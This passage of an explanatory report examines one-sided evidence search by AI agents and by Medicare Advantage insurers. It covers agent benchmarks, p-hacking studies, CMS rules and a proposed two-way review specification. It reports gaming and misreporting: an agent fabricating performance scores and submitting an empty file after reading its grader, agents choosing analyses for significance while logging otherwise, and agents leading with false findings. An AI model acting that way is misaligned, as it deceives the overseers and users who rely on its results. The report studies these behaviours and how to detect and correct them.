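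Newer agents also stop early. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, to update the user instructions for software after a change or a reported gap. In 33.1% of the 1,267 edits examined, the agent had missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it had corrected the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) likewise found that agents often answered before they had gathered enough evidence, although they reasoned well when given all of it.

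The number of searches an agent makes, however, does not show whether it was careful or looked for evidence against its answer. That requires a record of what the searches were for and what they returned. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), runs that ended in a wrong answer were about twice as long as successful ones, and in roughly half or more of the failed runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning that found the correct answer at its seventh step and then made more than ten further searches. In other runs, the same agent answered from partial evidence.

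### Reward training and skipped work

Another comparison is with agents that avoid work they are supposed to do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, tracing faults in computer logs and speeding up a program. Each task could be done honestly but also had shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file meant for the grader or skipping a required check.

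Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The gap appeared in all four kinds of task.

In one case, R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report the model's performance. It read the program that would check its submission and saw that it looked only for a model file and a set of scores. R1-Zero then made up plausible scores and submitted an empty file.

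The comparison supports a link between reward training and shortcuts, but the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in the use of rewards. Reward training also need not lead to shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, took none on the standard tasks. On harder versions, their rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, and every other model's rate rose too. Honest solutions to the harder versions typically needed 23 actions instead of 12. This fits the earlier argument that the effort of a search can be enough to discourage it, although harder tasks may also encourage shortcuts for other reasons.

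Thaman made shortcuts harder by hiding files the agents did not need, protecting the grading programs and checking the intermediate steps. This cut the average rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed.

The benchmark shows that some agents will avoid laborious work when they can get credit without it, but it does not measure whether they look harder for evidence on one side. An agent that skips a check may miss errors in either direction, and inventing a result is different from searching one-sidedly.

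### Has anyone rewarded an agent for findings on one side?

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on a reward for findings in one direction and then measured which evidence it looked for. The studies above show agents neglecting counter-evidence and stopping too early, but none shows an agent learning an add-only search. Luna's searches became one-sided because of a name in the user's message. *EchoSpec* rewarded its agents for correct answers, whichever claim those answers supported.

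Two studies each cover part of the missing experiment. Oikonomou and Raonic, discussed earlier, gave models a one-sided goal, but only in a prompt. Xiao and colleagues measured which side the opened documents favored in 4,800 runs by deep research agents. They describe how an early document that supports one side can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more documents on that side and stop before finding any on the other side. Their method could show whether agents had learned to search one-sidedly, but they did not reward the agents for reaching a particular conclusion.

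A direct test could use the list of diagnoses from the first section. Researchers would train one copy of a model with a reward for each diagnosis it added and another with a reward for each error it corrected in either direction. They would then give both copies new records and count how often each checked an existing diagnosis. A third copy without this training would show how much of any asymmetry existed beforehand.

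## Do AI agents that analyse data favor significant results?

AI agents that analyze data often report a statistically significant result when asked for a compelling finding, even if the data contain no real effects. They search through possible analyses instead of documents. On some tasks, though, some agents choose the same analysis whatever the result.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a test of a nonexistent effect comes out significant about 5% of the time. This holds only if the researcher chose the test before seeing the results. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of nonexistent effects has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result. Specification search means trying many analyses, for instance with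 different outcomes, groups of people or control variables, and keeping a favorable one. The analyst can report that result truthfully and still mislead readers who don't know about the other analyses.

### A job program with no effect

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 randomized trials of an employment program that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The researchers told four AI agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants. They also asked the agents to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding.

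An analysis chosen in advance would have been significant in about 5% of the trials, but the agents reported a significant finding in 54% to 98%. The last two columns show how the reports with significant findings began.

| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Opening gave no concrete reason to doubt it | Opening said the finding did not hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 85% | 1% |
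| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 70% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 35% | 54% |

The agents differ more when the openings of their reports are taken into account. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all reports that opened with a false finding and no reason to doubt it, which is about 83% for GPT-6-Luna and 19% for Opus 5.5. Opus's reports with significant findings mentioned a median of 378 tests, compared with 90 for GPT-6-Luna, so less searching does not explain its lower share.

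The researchers did not repeat these trials with a neutral request, so it is unclear how much the word "compelling" contributed. To check whether the result was limited to simulated data, they gave GPT-6-Luna data from three published studies after shuffling the treatment or inventing one, so that no real effect remained. The model reported a significant finding in 97% of these 102 datasets.

### Would the agent have chosen the same analysis anyway?

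An agent that reports a significant result may have chosen its analysis because the result was significant, or it may have chosen the same analysis whatever the data showed. Researchers can test this by restarting an AI agent with no memory, giving it different data, and seeing whether it chooses the same analysis. They can rarely do this with people, who remember what they found.

Writing as a group that favors more open immigration, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna whether people in countries with more immigrants are less supportive of welfare programs, and told it to lead with the most compelling finding. The data covered 154,921 survey respondents in 46 countries. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions, and all six estimates were negative. It led with support for unemployed people because that had "the clearest negative estimate," with a p-value of 0.0123.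 In its log, the agent had described running the other five regressions as a "breadth check" and not a decision driven by results.

The replay method tests that description in five steps:

1. The agent saves its chosen analysis as a program that can run on other data.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the original data. Here, each contained all the respondents from 16 of the 46 countries.
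3. They run the saved program on each subsample. Subsamples with a p-value of 0.0123 or less go in a favorable group, and the rest go in another.
4. They give each subsample to a fresh agent with the original prompt. Here, they used 500 subsamples from each group.
5. Each new agent describes the analysis it chose and then compares it with the original. The two match if they use the same statistical model and test the same hypothesis.

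The new agents chose the original analysis in 79 of the 500 favorable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of the 500 others (6.4%). The choice therefore depended on the result, contrary to what the agent had written in its log.

Sorting the subsamples first saves money because running a finished program takes much less time than having an agent choose an analysis. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long. The researchers can therefore screen many subsamples and run agents only on the ones they need.

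### Correcting the p-value

The correction answers a question about a world with no real effect. Among the occasions when the agent chooses this analysis, how often would the p-value be as low as the one it reported? Call the reported p-value *u*. Bayes' rule gives:

- P(p ≤ *u*, given that the agent chose the analysis) = P(p ≤ *u*) × P(agent chooses it, given p ≤ *u*) / P(agent chooses it)

If there is no real effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so P(p ≤ *u*) is just *u*. The remaining ratio is called λ. It compares how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks at least this favorable with how often it chooses it overall. The formula becomes:

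- corrected p-value = *u* × λ

The replays supply both parts of λ. Let *a*₁ be the rate at which new agents choose the analysis in favorable subsamples, and *a*₀ the rate in the others. With no real effect, a fraction *u* of datasets would be favorable, so:

- λ = *a*₁ / (*u* × *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *a*₀)

In the immigration example, *u* = 0.0123, *a*₁ = 0.158 and *a*₀ = 0.064. This gives λ = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of about 0.030, which is still below 0.05.

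Counting datasets shows why. Out of 10,000 datasets with no real effect, 123 would have a p-value of 0.0123 or less. The agent would choose this analysis for about 19 of those (15.8%) and about 632 of the other 9,877 (6.4%). So it would report this analysis about 651 times, and the p-value would be 0.0123 or less in about 19 of those reports (3%).

If λ is 1, the choice did not depend on the result and the p-value needs no correction. A λ above 1 raises the p-value. Each λ applies only to the p-value used to sort the subsamples. The 2.42 from this example therefore cannot correct a different finding with a p-value of 0.03, which would need its own sorting and λ.

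A simpler method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With six tests, the corrected p-value would be about 0.074, so the finding would no longer be significant. This correction allows for the possibility that the agent always picks the lowest p-value, but the replays suggest that this agent's choice depended less on the result.

### Minimum wages: three agents that selected and one that did not

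Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from David Card and Alan Krueger's famous study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase. The data cover 410 fast-food restaurants, before and after the increase, in New Jersey and neighboring Pennsylvania, which did not raise its minimum wage. Gunsilius's team asked agents to explore several defensible analyses and lead with the most statistically compelling finding, then replayed each agent about 3,000 times on subsamples of 150 restaurants.

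GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase raised employment by about three workers per restaurant. The table shows how often each agent chose its original analysis again when replayed.

| Agent | Reported p-value | Same analysis, favorable subsamples | Same analysis, other subsamples | λ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 |
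| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, disguised data | 0.040 | 77.7% | 77.2% | 1.01 | 0.041 |

The three GPT agents chose their original analysis almost twice as often when it looked favorable. Sonnet 5.5 showed no such pattern, and in 97% of its replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. In one run, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence."

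Sonnet sometimes recognized the data. It named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its replays, so it might have been copying their published analysis. When the researchers changed the names, dates and scales to test this, Sonnet named Card and Krueger less often, but λ barely changed.

The same model reported a significant finding in 74% of the job program trials, so it was not restrained on every task. One possible reason is that the minimum-wage study has an obvious main outcome, employment, whereas the job program had 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up date, none of them clearly the main one.

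Most of GPT-6-Luna's individual choices were reasonable, and an AI reviewer found no major error in 98.5% of its minimum-wage analyses. But how it measured employment and whether it adjusted for the restaurant chain strongly affected whether the result was significant. In the replays, the model chose each option for these two decisions between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result. A reviewer who sees only the final analysis cannot detect this, just as someone who checks the diagnoses an insurer added cannot see the deletions the insurer never looked for.

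Agents sometimes try to correct for their own searching. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests in its original run, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On the subsamples, its counts ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended on how much each run happened to search. In the job program trials, no agent gave the corrected figure as the p-value of its main finding.

### What the method assumes

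The saved program must produce a valid p-value for an analysis chosen in advance, and the agent must accurately describe what it did. The correction will not fix buggy code or a misreported analysis. The method also requires independent units to sample, such as people or whole countries, which rules out many datasets that follow one economy over time.

The agent must also behave on subsamples much as it does on the full data. That is harder to guarantee, because a weak pattern that influences the agent's choice in the full data may be invisible in a subsample, and more replays cannot solve this problem. The proof also relies on subsamples that are a small fraction of a large dataset, but the immigration subsamples contained 35% of only 46 countries.

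The last condition is that nobody changed the prompt or data in response to the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines what can happen when researchers use language models to label text before analyzing it. By choosing among 18 models and a few prompt wordings, a researcher could get a false significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. This differs from specification search because the researcher is choosing how to create the data instead of how to analyze them. If a person picked the labels this way and then handed them to an agent, replaying the agent would not reveal the selection.

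### How well does the correction work?

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the truth. Their replay test is stricter than using the corrected p-value alone, because a finding counts as significant only if that p-value would stay below 0.05 after allowing for chance variation in the replays. All the results below are for GPT-6-Luna.

| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant by the replay test | Significant by a test chosen in advance |
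|---|---|---|---|
| Job program, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% |
| Three published studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% |
| Job program raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Job program raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The method removed nearly all the false findings but also missed real ones. With the smaller employment effect, it detected an effect about half the time, compared with 79% for a researcher who knew in advance to test employment.

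It is conservative partly because it lacks information. In the first row, the researchers ran 640 replays for each finding, yet for 19 of the 99 findings no replay chose the original analysis. The method cannot estimate λ in these cases, so it treats the findings as not significant. An open-ended request makes this more likely because it gives the agent many analyses to choose from.

In a separate check, the researchers told agents how to select which analysis to report. One rule was to report a particular analysis if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The corrected p-value estimated from the replays was 0.366, close to the exact answer of 0.350. When the rule was always to report the same analysis, λ was exactly 1.

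The main cost is running the agents. According to Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, one AI analysis of this kind costs about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, the 1,000 immigration replays would cost about $1,700, and 3,000 minimum-wage replays about $5,000. These totals are rough because that paper used different models and tasks. The replays can run in parallel, and dividing them efficiently between the two groups of subsamples cut the number needed by a factor of three to five.

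### Do an agent's assigned beliefs matter?

In the replay experiment, the request about immigration came from a pro-immigration group, yet the agent led with a finding that immigration reduces support for welfare. When the researchers reran the full analysis 20 times, 13 runs led with the same finding. With an otherwise identical request from a group opposed to immigration, 11 of 20 runs did, so the agent was selecting for a clear result regardless of which side it helped.

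Miao and colleagues had found the opposite with an older model. They told agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold one of two opposing views, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, saw the results after every round, then chose one analysis to report. In the first round, agents with opposing views got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose what to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Across all four questions studied, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review for major errors.

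When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment, they got similar results with Sonnet 4.6. Of the 37 analyses that passed review, 22 were significant in the direction of the assigned view. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none were. But GPT-6-Luna reported significant findings in 98% of the job program trials, so an agent that resists an assigned belief may still yield to a request for a compelling finding.

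Miao and colleagues also propose the m-value, which measures how extreme a finding is compared with the results of other analyses that agents might have run on the same data. GPT-6-Luna's immigration finding had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable. The replays still detected selection, because an agent can report a finding mainly when it is significant even if the finding is typical of the available analyses.

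### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same immigration question but found the bias at a later stage. They ran Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three versions of the prompt. In every run, the agent had to write a plan before analyzing the data, carry out the plan, and conclude whether the evidence supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

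One version of the prompt told the agent that it believed the hypothesis. The average estimate barely changed for either agent. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In another version, the agent was told to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favor of the hypothesis rose from 2 (10%) to 18 (90%). Its estimates changed much less. The share that were negative and significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a rise that could also be due to chance. Codex supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

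Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to leaving out decision rules, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. That can explain only part of the change, because the number of plans without a rule rose from 9 to 12, while the number of favorable verdicts rose by 16. Even among the 8 runs whose plans included a rule, at least 6 supported the hypothesis. The bigger change was that Claude Code mostly stopped using the rules in its conclusions, even when it had written them. Ten of the original 20 conclusions cited a rule from the plan, but only 2 did after the instruction to find support.

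The researchers conclude that the bias was in interpretation, not estimation. However, their estimates include every analysis the agent ran, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code with the original prompt. If an agent runs a balanced set of analyses and then emphasizes the favorable ones, the full set will still look unbiased. The result is good evidence that Claude Code did not fill its search with favorable analyses, but it does not show that the agent gave all its analyses equal weight.

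### Why do the studies differ?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one analysis the agent chose to lead with, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all of them. Choosing a favorable result from a balanced set would affect only the first measure. Both studies found asymmetry in what agents acted on. Only Miao and colleagues, who recorded the results of each round, directly showed agents with opposing goals or beliefs diverging while they searched.

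The instructions also differed. Alizadeh and colleagues required a written plan, insisted on all six welfare questions and told the agents not to tune their results. In the job program trials, the agents could pick any outcome after seeing the data. A significant effect in either direction was enough, whereas only a negative effect would support the immigration hypothesis. The models differed too. No study changed these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. A written plan might well help, but GPT-6-Luna and Sonnet 5.5 also resisted assigned beliefs in an experiment where they could see results as they worked.

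These experiments varied the agents' instructions but not what training rewarded. An agent that is asked for a compelling result and leads with its most significant one may simply be following instructions. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explicit prompting led AI analysts to inflate their estimates, while hinting at a preferred direction had only modest effects. An agent can also openly decline an instruction, as Sonnet 5.5 did with the minimum-wage data. Training that rewarded significant findings would tend to make such refusals rarer. Replaying an agent on the same subsamples before and after such training would show whether λ had risen.

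## What would a rule to search both ways require?

A rule to search both ways could require equal effort, equal standards of proof or equal action. Equal effort means that the agent looks as hard for unsupported codes as for missing diagnoses. Equal standards mean that it needs to be as certain to delete a code as to add one. Equal action means that it corrects both kinds of error when it finds them. An insurer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

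### Why equal effort finds fewer wrong entries

The earlier list of 1,000 diagnoses included 100 that were unsupported and omitted another 100. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients now has records of five visits, each true diagnosis appears in only one of the five, and readers never overlook anything. A reader can justify adding a diagnosis with a single record, but can justify deleting one only after finding no support for it in any of the five.

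| Records read per patient | Missing diagnoses found | Codes shown to be unsupported | Supported codes whose support nobody has found yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 720 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 360 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 180 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An insurer that checks four of the five records for both missing diagnoses and wrong codes has searched equally hard in both directions. It can add 80 diagnoses but cannot yet prove that any code is wrong, so its review has the same result as one that only adds codes.

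The insurer could delete codes on weaker evidence. After four records, 280 codes have no known support, but only 100 of them (36%) are actually unsupported. Deleting all 280 would hold deletions to a much lower standard than additions, each of which rests on a passage anyone can check. Holding both to the same standard therefore requires more reading before a deletion than before an addition.

An insurer can also read the same pages but set different standards for adding and deleting diagnoses. For example, it might add a diagnosis whenever a note mentions it but delete one only when a note says the patient does not have it. Medicare applies the same test in both cases, which is whether the medical record supports the code, so deleting a code does not require proof that the patient does not have the condition.

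The case of Elevance Health, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, shows how a company can find unfavorable evidence and still fail to act on it as it would on favorable evidence. In a February 2026 sanctions notice, CMS wrote that since November 2018 Elevance had not used the required electronic systems to correct codes it had identified as unsupported, and had instead sent the information on encrypted USB drives. According to RISE Health's *CMS warns Elevance Health of potential MA enrollment freeze*, Elevance had found the codes in its own reviews of medical records, and CMS had told the company in writing six times to change its method. Healthcare Dive reported that CMS also said Elevance had asked it not to recover the money tied to these codes.

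In May 2026 Elevance paid CMS $342 million, which an Elevance vice president called the "total overpayment amount," according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Elevance pays CMS $342M amid Medicare Advantage sanctions threat*. Elevance had looked for unsupported codes and told CMS about them, so it would have largely complied with a rule that required only searching and disclosure.

### The rule that CMS proposed in 2014

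In January 2014, CMS proposed a rule that would have barred insurers from designing chart reviews only to find diagnoses that would raise their payments. Reviews would have had to look for errors in the submitted codes, whether correcting them would raise or lower the payment. *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2015 Policy and Technical Changes* (2014), the final version of that year's regulations, describes the proposal and what became of it.

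The proposal governed only the design of reviews that an insurer chose to conduct. It set no minimum for how much effort an insurer had to make or how sure it had to be before deleting a code. A separate part of the same regulations made insurers act on unfavorable findings too, by requiring them to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it.

CMS received about 25 letters on this and related proposals. Many commenters called the two-way rule vague and too broad. Some, including insurers, thought it would make insurers verify every diagnosis from every doctor, while others thought it would restrict which records insurers could review. Commenters also worried about reviews done for other purposes, such as checking bills or improving quality scores.

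In May 2014 CMS dropped the proposal without giving a reason, so we don't know which objection, if any, persuaded it. It stressed that the existing requirements on certification and medical records still applied. Limiting the rule to the charts an insurer had already chosen to read would have answered the fear of having to verify everything, but CMS did not publish a revised version.

One commenter on the 60-day rule similarly feared a "boundless duty to troll medical records" and asked CMS to confirm that insurers need not search for overpayments without a specific reason. CMS did not confirm this. It replied that it had always expected insurers to have appropriate procedures for evaluating their payments, but did not say how much searching those procedures should involve.

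In the same document, CMS adopted a one-way rule that favors deletions. Insurers can add or delete codes for 13 months after the end of the year in which doctors made the diagnoses. After that, they can submit only corrections that lower their payment. Commenters complained that this asymmetry would not make payments more accurate, and CMS answered that 13 months was long enough.

A deadline for additions makes sense because insurers already have a reason to search for them promptly. But as one commenter pointed out, an insurer might discover after the deadline that a patient listed as having diabetes with acute complications has diabetes without them. If the insurer can only delete the wrong code, it may lose the whole payment for diabetes, which gives it a reason not to look for such mistakes. The commenter wanted insurers to be able to replace the wrong code with the correct one, so that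 they would lose only the difference in payment.

### What does the 2026 guidance say?

The health department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published voluntary guidance on the same subject, the *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance*, on February 3, 2026. It lists risk adjustment practices that OIG considers potentially fraudulent or abusive. The law firm Frier Levitt reproduces the relevant items, as does the coding specialist Murphy in *You need to have it both ways*.

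One item is "failing to remove diagnosis codes previously submitted to CMS" after chart reviews have produced "information that those codes were unsupported or otherwise invalid." This wording calls for equal action on what reviews find, but it does not cover an insurer whose reviews never produce such information because it asks coders only for new diagnoses. It also leaves open whether a coder's failure to list a code counts as such information, which was much of the dispute between UnitedHealth and the government.

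Another item concerns prompting doctors to add diagnoses "that patients did not have" or that had no effect on their care. The inspector general includes "prompts generated by artificial intelligence algorithms" that reach doctors through electronic medical records. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) points out that the guidance does not prohibit AI. This item also does not cover software that suggests only diagnoses for conditions the doctor treated but forgot to enter, even if the software never suggests removing a diagnosis.

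Frier Levitt concludes that a chart-review program "cannot operate in one direction only," and Murphy reads the guidance much the same way. This reading goes further than the item about failing to remove codes. It has better support in an existing CMS requirement, noted by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), that insurers monitor the accuracy of their risk adjustment data. An insurer can hardly do that without looking for unsupported codes.

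The inspector general cannot penalize anyone just for ignoring voluntary guidance. But Frier Levitt argues that the guidance could matter in a False Claims Act case, because a healthcare provider that continues a practice after the inspector general has publicly criticized it will find it harder to deny that it acted knowingly. The same reasoning seems to apply to insurers. The government was already pursuing such cases without the guidance. In October 2026 Independence Blue Cross agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to withdraw inaccurate codes (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*). The allegations cover 2017 to 2021, years before the guidance came out.

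### A specification for an AI agent

Neither the proposal nor the guidance covers what an AI agent should do with a particular record. The following specification is an untested illustration for an agent that searches patients' records on behalf of an insurer.

1. Before opening any record, the agent writes down which visits are eligible, which queries it will run and when it will stop.
2. It runs a pair of queries for every listed code and every possible addition. For depression, one query looks for a diagnosis or treatment. The other looks for negative screening tests and for notes that the condition has resolved.
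3. It stops when it has searched all the eligible records, whatever it has found by then.
4. It logs every search, including non-findings, and notes any pages that were missing or illegible.
5. Before the insurer removes a code, a second reviewer who knows which diagnosis to look for reads the records again.

The results lead to different actions depending on whether the diagnosis is already on the list:

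| What the agent found | Diagnosis already listed | Diagnosis not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Support, and nothing against it | Keep | Add |
| Evidence on both sides | Second review | Second review |
| No support in a complete set of records | Second review, then remove | Do not add |
| No support, but some records are missing | Request the records | Do not add yet |

The fixed stopping rule prevents the agent from ending its search as soon as it finds favorable evidence. If it could stop at the first supporting note, it might add a diagnosis of vascular disease because a doctor suspected it in March, without reading the June note in which tests ruled it out.

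A log of all the agent's searches covers more than companies usually record. Frier Levitt advises companies to document how they review, accept and reject the codes that AI suggests. If the agent never searches for unsupported codes, there is no suggestion to document, but the log would show that the search is missing.

When a record is missing, the insurer can benefit from delay, because it keeps collecting money for the doubtful code until someone resolves it. The specification therefore also needs a time limit, after which the insurer must report the code to CMS as unresolved.

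For the 80-year-old man in the earlier example, the insurer would add vascular disease and would remove depression once a second reviewer had confirmed the deletion. Medicare would then pay the correct amount.

Requiring a second review before removals but not before ordinary additions is itself asymmetric, and it favors the insurer. The justification is that an addition comes with a passage that anyone can check later, whereas a removal is based on not having found one. CMS could reduce the imbalance by requiring a second review of a random sample of additions.

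### Committing to an analysis before the model exists

Writing down the queries in advance is modeled on preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and method before seeing the data. They then cannot keep changing the analysis until it gives the result they want.

This works less well when a language model produces the data, for example by labeling texts. Because the model is already available, a researcher can try many prompts in private, find one that gives the desired result, preregister it and run it again. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop the procedure on current models, then preregister it with a precise description of which future models will qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released afterward, which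 the researcher could not have used when tuning the prompt.

To test the idea, the researchers gave language models two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, they read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. In the full set of diaries, the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model using it labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

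Most manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next one released: 17 of 23 in the review task (73.9%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%). The researchers also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

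Tuning does not explain all of the repeated successes. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) crossed the 53% line. A combination that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so it was hardly more likely to succeed than any other. A model guessing at random would cross the line about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that the usual 5% significance standard would require 59%. In the review task, searching for good combinations did help, since those that had worked once worked again 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all valid results.

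The researcher would have to commit in advance as well as use a newer model, because otherwise they could search again on that model. Four of the six models released after the preregistration had at least one combination that produced a false result. A researcher could also preregister many combinations and report only the one that worked. Some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicate entries or by eventually making every entry public. The protocol's main drawback is the wait for a new model, a median of about 10 days in the period studied.

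Preregistration prevents an agent from adapting its search to the results, but an insurer could preregister an add-only review and carry it out as planned. So the rule has to specify what the agent must search for as well as when it commits to the search. For chart reviews, the natural time to commit is before the insurer retrieves the charts from doctors.

### Would such a rule work in practice?

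An agent could comply in name only by pairing every serious search for support with a search for the exact words "the patient does not have depression," which doctors rarely write. Counting queries would not catch this. It would be a poor measure even of an honest agent, because instructions to look for counter-evidence helped only some of the AI models in the tests described earlier. A better rule would require the agent to find a minimum share of unsupported codes, which CMS could check on charts whose errors it already knows.

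The extra work is a stronger objection for some insurers than for others. An insurer that already reads all five records of each of the 1,000 patients makes 5,000 readings to find missing diagnoses. Its agent can look for unsupported codes in the same text, so the main addition is the second review. An insurer that reads only a few selected records would have to do much more. Checking the 1,000 listed codes separately would take about 3,200 readings, even if readers stopped as soon as they found support. That is an average of three for each of the 900 supported codes and five for each of the 100 unsupported ones.

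The check may also cost more than it saves when unsupported codes are rare. At the earlier prices of $20 a search and $1,000 a code, a search that catches 80% of unsupported codes saves more than it costs only if more than 2.5% of codes are unsupported. A sensible rule would have the insurer check a random sample first and continue only if more than 2.5% of the codes in it were unsupported.

Wrongful deletions are the most serious risk. As the earlier examples showed, deleting every code that lacks support after an incomplete search can remove more supported codes than unsupported ones. The specification guards against this by treating an incomplete search as unfinished and requiring a second review, though two reviewers can still miss the same note. After its deadline, CMS accepts only deletions, so an insurer that deletes a supported code then may be unable to restore it. Insurers should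 therefore finish two-way reviews before the deadline, and CMS could let them restore a mistakenly deleted code if they can point to the supporting record.

A two-way rule could also create a false balance if most errors are of one kind. Doctors may forget to record many diagnoses and enter few wrong ones. A rule that demanded similar numbers of additions and deletions would then push the agent to remove supported codes. The rule should instead give each kind of error the same chance of being found. An agent searching such a list could then comply fully and still make far more additions than deletions. Once a random sample has shown that unsupported codes are rare, the agent can spend most of its time on omissions. It should keep sampling the listed codes, though, because the pattern can change, for instance when doctors start using software that suggests diagnoses.

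## Can audits detect a one-sided search?

An audit of results can find errors left by a one-sided search, but an auditor usually needs evidence of how the agent worked to tell whether the search was one-sided. Only under certain conditions can readers correct for the agent's motives by discounting its favorable evidence, which makes audits more important than they would otherwise be.

### When silence is bad news

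Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyzed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. The salesman can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman reveals everything that matters. Milgrom credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

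Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the salesman can prove what it is. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so anyone with a better product would gain by proving it. Buyers would then assume that a silent salesman's product was between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so anyone above 25 would speak up too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the salesman with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

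Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Investors may not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

Suppose 300 of the 1,200 salesmen in the example don't know their product's quality. Unraveling now stops at about 33. Of the 900 who know the quality, the 600 above 33 disclose it and the 300 below stay silent, as do the 300 who don't know. Products of unknown quality average 50 and the ones whose quality is withheld average about 17, so silent salesmen's products average about 33. A salesman who knows his product is worth 30 is therefore better off silent. If a share *s* of salesmen don't know their product's quality, the cutoff is 100 × √*s* / (1 + √*s*).

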